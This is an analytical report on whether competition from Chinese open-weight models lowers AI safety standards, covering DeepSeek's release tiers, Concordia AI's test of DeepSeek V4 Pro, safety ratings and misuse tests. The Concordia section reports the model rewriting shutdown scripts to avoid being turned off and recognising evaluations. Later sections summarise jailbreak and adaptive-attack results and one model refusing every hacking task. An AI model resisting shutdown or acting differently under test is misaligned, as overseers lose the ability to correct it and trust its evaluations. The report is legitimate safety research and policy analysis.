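In the first situation, DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval. In the second, it has to do neither in this area. The model is just as capable and as easy to misuse, but the standard for releasing it is lower because a rival has published a stronger model.

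Closed models can have a similar effect at the top of the scale. A DeepSeek model that scores 82 is in L3 when the best closed model scores 80. If an American company then releases a closed model that scores 90, the same DeepSeek model drops to L2, and DeepSeek no longer has to prove a safety margin before publishing the weights. Criminals cannot download the American model or an open equivalent, so the marginal-risk argument for relaxing the rule is much weaker than in the first case.

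Published accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no requirement that the rival's model be safe. A careless developer could therefore lower the requirements for DeepSeek by releasing a model first. If every developer had DeepSeek's rule, the first to reach a new level would do the full analysis and the others could do less. But if a developer without such a rule got there first, nobody would have to do the full analysis.

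The rule may also have a benefit. It gives developers a reason to wait rather than be the first to publish a new dangerous ability. If they all followed it, they might hold back, as long as each believed the others would also wait.

The red lines only partly limit this slippage. They come from version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. According to 观察者网, there are five red lines for the four areas, and each depends on where the model is used, where the threat comes from and what the model can do. The same ability may therefore be acceptable in a monitored service but cross a red line in a model that anyone can run.

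The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had applied version 1.0 to existing models. It used red lines for intolerable risk and yellow lines as early warnings, and found that no model had crossed a red line. The models dated from early and mid-2025, so the finding offers little reassurance about models from late 2026.

Suppose the red line for hacking in an open release is a score of 70. DeepSeek has a new model that scores 75, and the best open-weight model scores 65. The new model is in L2, and DeepSeek withholds the weights because red-line analysis shows that the model is over the line. A rival then publishes a model that scores 78, which moves DeepSeek's model down to L1. 程 lists red-line analysis only for L2 and L3, so DeepSeek could then publish a model it had itself considered too dangerous.

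DeepSeek says it will not release any model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. Its staff must also record how much risk a model adds and how much has accumulated from all such releases. The second figure would show if many small additions were adding up, but the policy apparently sets no limit on the total. The red lines therefore constrain DeepSeek less when another developer has already crossed them than when DeepSeek would be the first. Requiring a red-line analysis for L1 models too would fix this.

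### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, plays an unusually large part in these arrangements. It co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, co-wrote another with Z.ai, and runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. A week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia released the results of a safety test that DeepSeek had commissioned.

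Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek paid for the work, but the two companies agreed on the fee in advance and DeepSeek had no power to change or block the findings. These terms are reasonable protection against interference in a single report, but Concordia, like any paid evaluator, still has an interest in being hired again.

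In loss-of-control tests without external safeguards, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being turned off. With the safeguards on, it did so in 12%. Downloaded copies lack these safeguards.

Concordia found that V4 Pro has only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. It advises caution in interpreting these results because the model often recognised that it was being evaluated, including in the shutdown test, and may behave differently when it does not recognise a test. A month earlier, a separate Chinese safety group had reported that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). This makes the behaviour less likely to be specific to Concordia's setup.

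V4 Pro's resistance to misuse had improved a great deal since April but was still weak under attack. In Concordia's tests, attacks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. External safeguards restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia tested the model only through an interface, so the results don't cover attacks in which someone downloads the weights and retrains the model.

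Concordia judged V4 Pro's dangerous abilities to be weaker than those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested. Under the new tiers in DeepSeek's policy, the model would therefore probably be in L1 in every area, and would need neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval. But Concordia found that the model could help people find and exploit security flaws, and that it might make some biology laboratory work easier for people who lack the knowledge. The attacker who broke into South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used a smaller DeepSeek model. Since the extra checks start only at the level of the best open-weight models, they would do little to prevent crimes that a weaker model is good enough for.

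### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held talks in May and September 2026, and AI was on the agenda as their governments prepared for the second meeting. In the weeks before that meeting, Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered "China–US AI talks", the new governance framework, and a warning by China's AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026).

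It is unclear whether the leaders discussed open weights at either meeting, but no visible restriction followed. Chinese companies were still publishing weights in December, and DeepSeek took its red lines from Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory rather than from an agreement between governments. The US government also continued to consider its own measures, including, in November, the rule on disclosing Chinese models.

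The two governments seem to share some fears. Loss of control and biological attacks would harm both countries, and officials or advisers in each have called for tests before release. Open weights are a harder subject because a limit on them would mostly burden Chinese companies.

China and the United States might find it easier to agree on when to release weights than on which models to withhold. British and American testers had only days between Kimi K3's launch online and the planned release of its weights. If developers in both countries always left several weeks between the two steps, each government could examine the other country's open models while there was still time to object, and neither would have to hand over secret weights. The Chinese government would still have to decide what to do when a model fails.

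## Ratings of safety practice across companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and DeepSeek may not be typical of the industry, and a few selected cases can easily suggest that standards are rising or falling. Several research groups have rated more developers against common criteria, some of them more than once. If Chinese open-weight releases were lowering standards everywhere, most of these ratings should have fallen since early 2025. Transparency scores fell sharply, but the leading American companies' safety grades hardly changed.

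### Safety grades since 2025

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on six subjects, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. They worked from public documents, test results and companies' answers to a questionnaire. An A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0. A company's overall score is the average of its six subject scores. The earlier figures in the table come from two previous editions, the December *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

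| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | 0.33 |

The average score of the five American companies fell from 1.87 in December to 1.78 in July 2026. xAI accounts for the whole decline, since the average for the other four rose slightly, from 2.04 to 2.07. The average for the three Chinese companies fell further, from 1.04 to 0.74. The gap between the two groups therefore widened, whereas one would expect it to narrow if American companies were lowering their standards to the level of their Chinese rivals.

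However, the overall score may not reflect the kind of change that matters most here. Anthropic's score fell by only 0.01 points in the edition that covers the withdrawal of its promise to pause, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. The reviewers liked the new framework's detail and its provisions for outside review, although one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Each subject counts for a sixth of the total, so dropping a full grade in one subject lowers the overall score by only 0.17 points.

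The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier commitments to pause, and that Meta had weakened its own. They objected that developers are allowed to apply their frameworks less strictly if competitors do less. The Future of Life Institute says this "incentivizes a collective race to the bottom". This is a reasonable warning about incentives, but the institute does not identify a case in which one company's exception led another to relax its rules.

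Chinese companies did better in some categories than they did overall. For current harms, a category that covers safety benchmark performance and incident handling, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C−, ahead of Meta (D−) and xAI (F). In December the reviewers had praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. But all three Chinese companies received an F for risk assessment in July 2026, down from a D or D+. Anthropic and OpenAI also fell in this category, from B to C+.

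The July edition used evidence up to 3 June 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Its grades therefore do not reflect how companies responded to GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. They also omit OpenAI's pauses and the precautions that Chinese developers took in the autumn.

### Who has a safety framework

Counting published frameworks gives a more favourable picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them in 2025. The number of companies with a framework therefore grew in the year after R1's release.

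R1 probably had little to do with this growth. Many of the companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write frameworks, and European and Californian rules gave them further reasons to do so. Vague and demanding frameworks also count equally in the total.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the contents of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%.

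These scores had barely changed since an earlier SaferAI round in 2025, when Anthropic had 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, are a poor comparison because they covered all of a company's public documents, while the later ones cover only its framework.

No Chinese developer appears in the ranking, because none had published a framework. The Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Z.ai had promised one in Seoul, as had France's Mistral, but Alibaba and DeepSeek had not. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. Z.ai has since helped write a template for open-weight developers, and DeepSeek published its release policy in December, although it soon disappeared from the company's website. The next ratings may therefore show Chinese developers catching up, at least in what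 they publish.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across companies. A company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best practice already found in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion.

A high score does not guarantee good conduct. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing its test results, despite a commitment to share them. The company's draft framework had included specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final version, published in August, omitted the thresholds. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives a similar example from Meta, which published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own framework. Companies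 can also do more than their policies require. Anthropic, for example, delayed a training run that its policy probably did not require it to delay. Ratings that use only public documents will also miss any careful work that a company does not publish.

### How much developers disclose

Transparency scores show the clearest decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclose 100 kinds of information about their most important models. Some of these concern safety directly, such as the results of risk tests, the effects of safeguards and the names of outside testers. Others cover training data, energy use and customers.

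The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. DeepSeek and Alibaba were new to the index, and together with Meta they averaged 30. Two other developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, and IBM's score of 95 was the highest in the index's history. Companies that publish their models' weights evidently differ widely in how much else they disclose.

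Mistral and Meta, which lost the most, also compete with Chinese developers for users of open-weight models. One would expect this pattern if such competition led companies to disclose less. But DeepSeek described R1's training method in some detail in its technical report, so its example gives competitors little reason to become more secretive. Lawsuits over training data and the wish to protect commercial secrets are at least as plausible explanations.

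Part of the decline comes from changes in the method. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and how people use the models. They also collected the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, whereas in 2024 every company submitted its own report. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so Mistral's 37-point fall may partly reflect the fact that it didn't prepare one in 2025.

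Some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues identify information that companies have stopped disclosing. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Withholding these figures does not in itself make a model more dangerous.

### Tests of misuse

SaferAI tested how models respond to dangerous requests, which ratings of documents cannot show. It compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with leading closed models on hacking and on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test with it.

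The wording of the tasks matters, since GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests when CAISI tested it. SaferAI's result is good evidence that the two developers set very different limits on what their models will help with, but weaker evidence about Chinese models in general, because it covers only one.

Other Chinese models have done much better. In November 2025, Holistic AI, a San Francisco company, gave each of several models about 300 prompts, including harmful requests and attempts to get around the safeguards through role-play. Kerravala (2025), in *The Chinese AI Surge*, reports the results:

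| Model | Safe responses | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | 81% | 42% |

MiniMax M2, an open-weight model, did as well as Claude and slightly better than GPT-4.5, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model. M2 differed far more from Kimi K2 than from any of the American models. Price competition among Chinese developers had not forced all of them to neglect refusal training.

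The evidence for M2's strength is modest. The article does not give the number of attack prompts. If there were 100, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, which is enough for an attacker who keeps trying. Holistic AI also sells tools for managing AI risks and recommends them in the article to companies that want to use Chinese models. This gives it an interest in finding that such models are usable but need supervision, which is roughly what it found. Most importantly, the test did not cover retraining, so M2 could match Claude on every prompt and still be much easier to misuse.

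Closed models can also score well on a fixed set of prompts and still be vulnerable to attack. *A Safety Report*, by researchers from Fudan University and three other institutions, found that GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 92% of the time on standard benchmarks, the highest rate of any model tested. Under attack, the worst-case rate of safe answers was below 6% for every model. The Next Web reported that the safety organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects.

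The cost of getting past a model's safeguards is a more useful measure. FAR.AI began publishing such a measure for four leading models in July 2026 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). If it were also applied to open-weight models, with retraining allowed, it would show how much protection remains after release.

### What experts expect from competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 272 experts, who rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025, put competitive dynamics level with dangerous capabilities as the most severe. Competitive dynamics averaged 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5. The experts answered in three rounds, and between rounds they could see one another's reasons and revise their answers.

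The experts put the chance that competition leads to a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% if organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. With practical countermeasures, they put it between 5% and 10%. Five other risks, including cyberattacks and weapons, stay above 10% even with countermeasures, so the experts seem to consider competition easier to manage than some of the dangers it could make worse.

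The survey is weaker evidence of a race to the bottom than the ranking suggests. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race among developers or states that increases the risk of releasing unsafe systems. The experts therefore judged how bad the results of such a race would be, not whether competition makes unsafe releases more likely. The definition also covers both rivalry between American companies and rivalry with China, and it does not mention open weights. The percentages are averages of personal judgments about events with no close precedent.

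### Looking for a cause

Even an accurately measured fall in standards would not show that Chinese releases caused it. Between the two latest editions of the AI Safety Index, Chinese developers published several strong models, but American companies also raced one another, sought military contracts and prepared for new laws. The panel lost two of its eight experts and gained one, and the institute added indicators on military use and safety incidents. For the first time, xAI did not return the questionnaire, and not returning it counts against a company. Any of these could move a score by a few tenths of a point.

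A better test would compare safeguards that a Chinese release makes less useful with safeguards that it does not affect. GLM-5.3 brought open-weight models close to some restricted closed models at building exploits. If no open-weight model made a similar advance in biology at the time, a closed developer had a new reason to relax its safeguards on hacking but not those on biology. In a hypothetical example, the developer's models refuse 90% of dangerous requests in both fields before the release, then 80% in hacking and 87% in biology afterwards. The 3-point fall in biology reflects company-wide changes, such as new management or a wish to annoy fewer customers. Subtracting it from the 10-point fall in hacking leaves 7 points as the best estimate of the release's effect.

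The estimate would be convincing only if refusals in the two fields had followed similar trends before the release, and if nothing else had affected refusals in hacking alone. The second condition is a problem because the Hugging Face break-in gave companies a separate reason to tighten their rules on hacking. Repeating the comparison for several releases and developers would help. To separate the effect of Chinese models from that of open weights in general, researchers could also look at what happened after an equally strong American open-weight release.

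OpenAI's own figures show that its safeguards against misuse for hacking became much stronger at about the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which counts against the idea that safety standards are simply declining. But without matching figures for biology and for other companies, nobody can tell whether the safeguards would have become even stronger if Z.ai had published nothing.

Researchers would need to run the same tests on every major model when it is released, since developers often withdraw or change closed models later. They would also need the dates on which companies changed their rules, and ideally the internal documents that explain why. Six American companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and those auditors might see such documents, but people who produce public ratings from published policies cannot.
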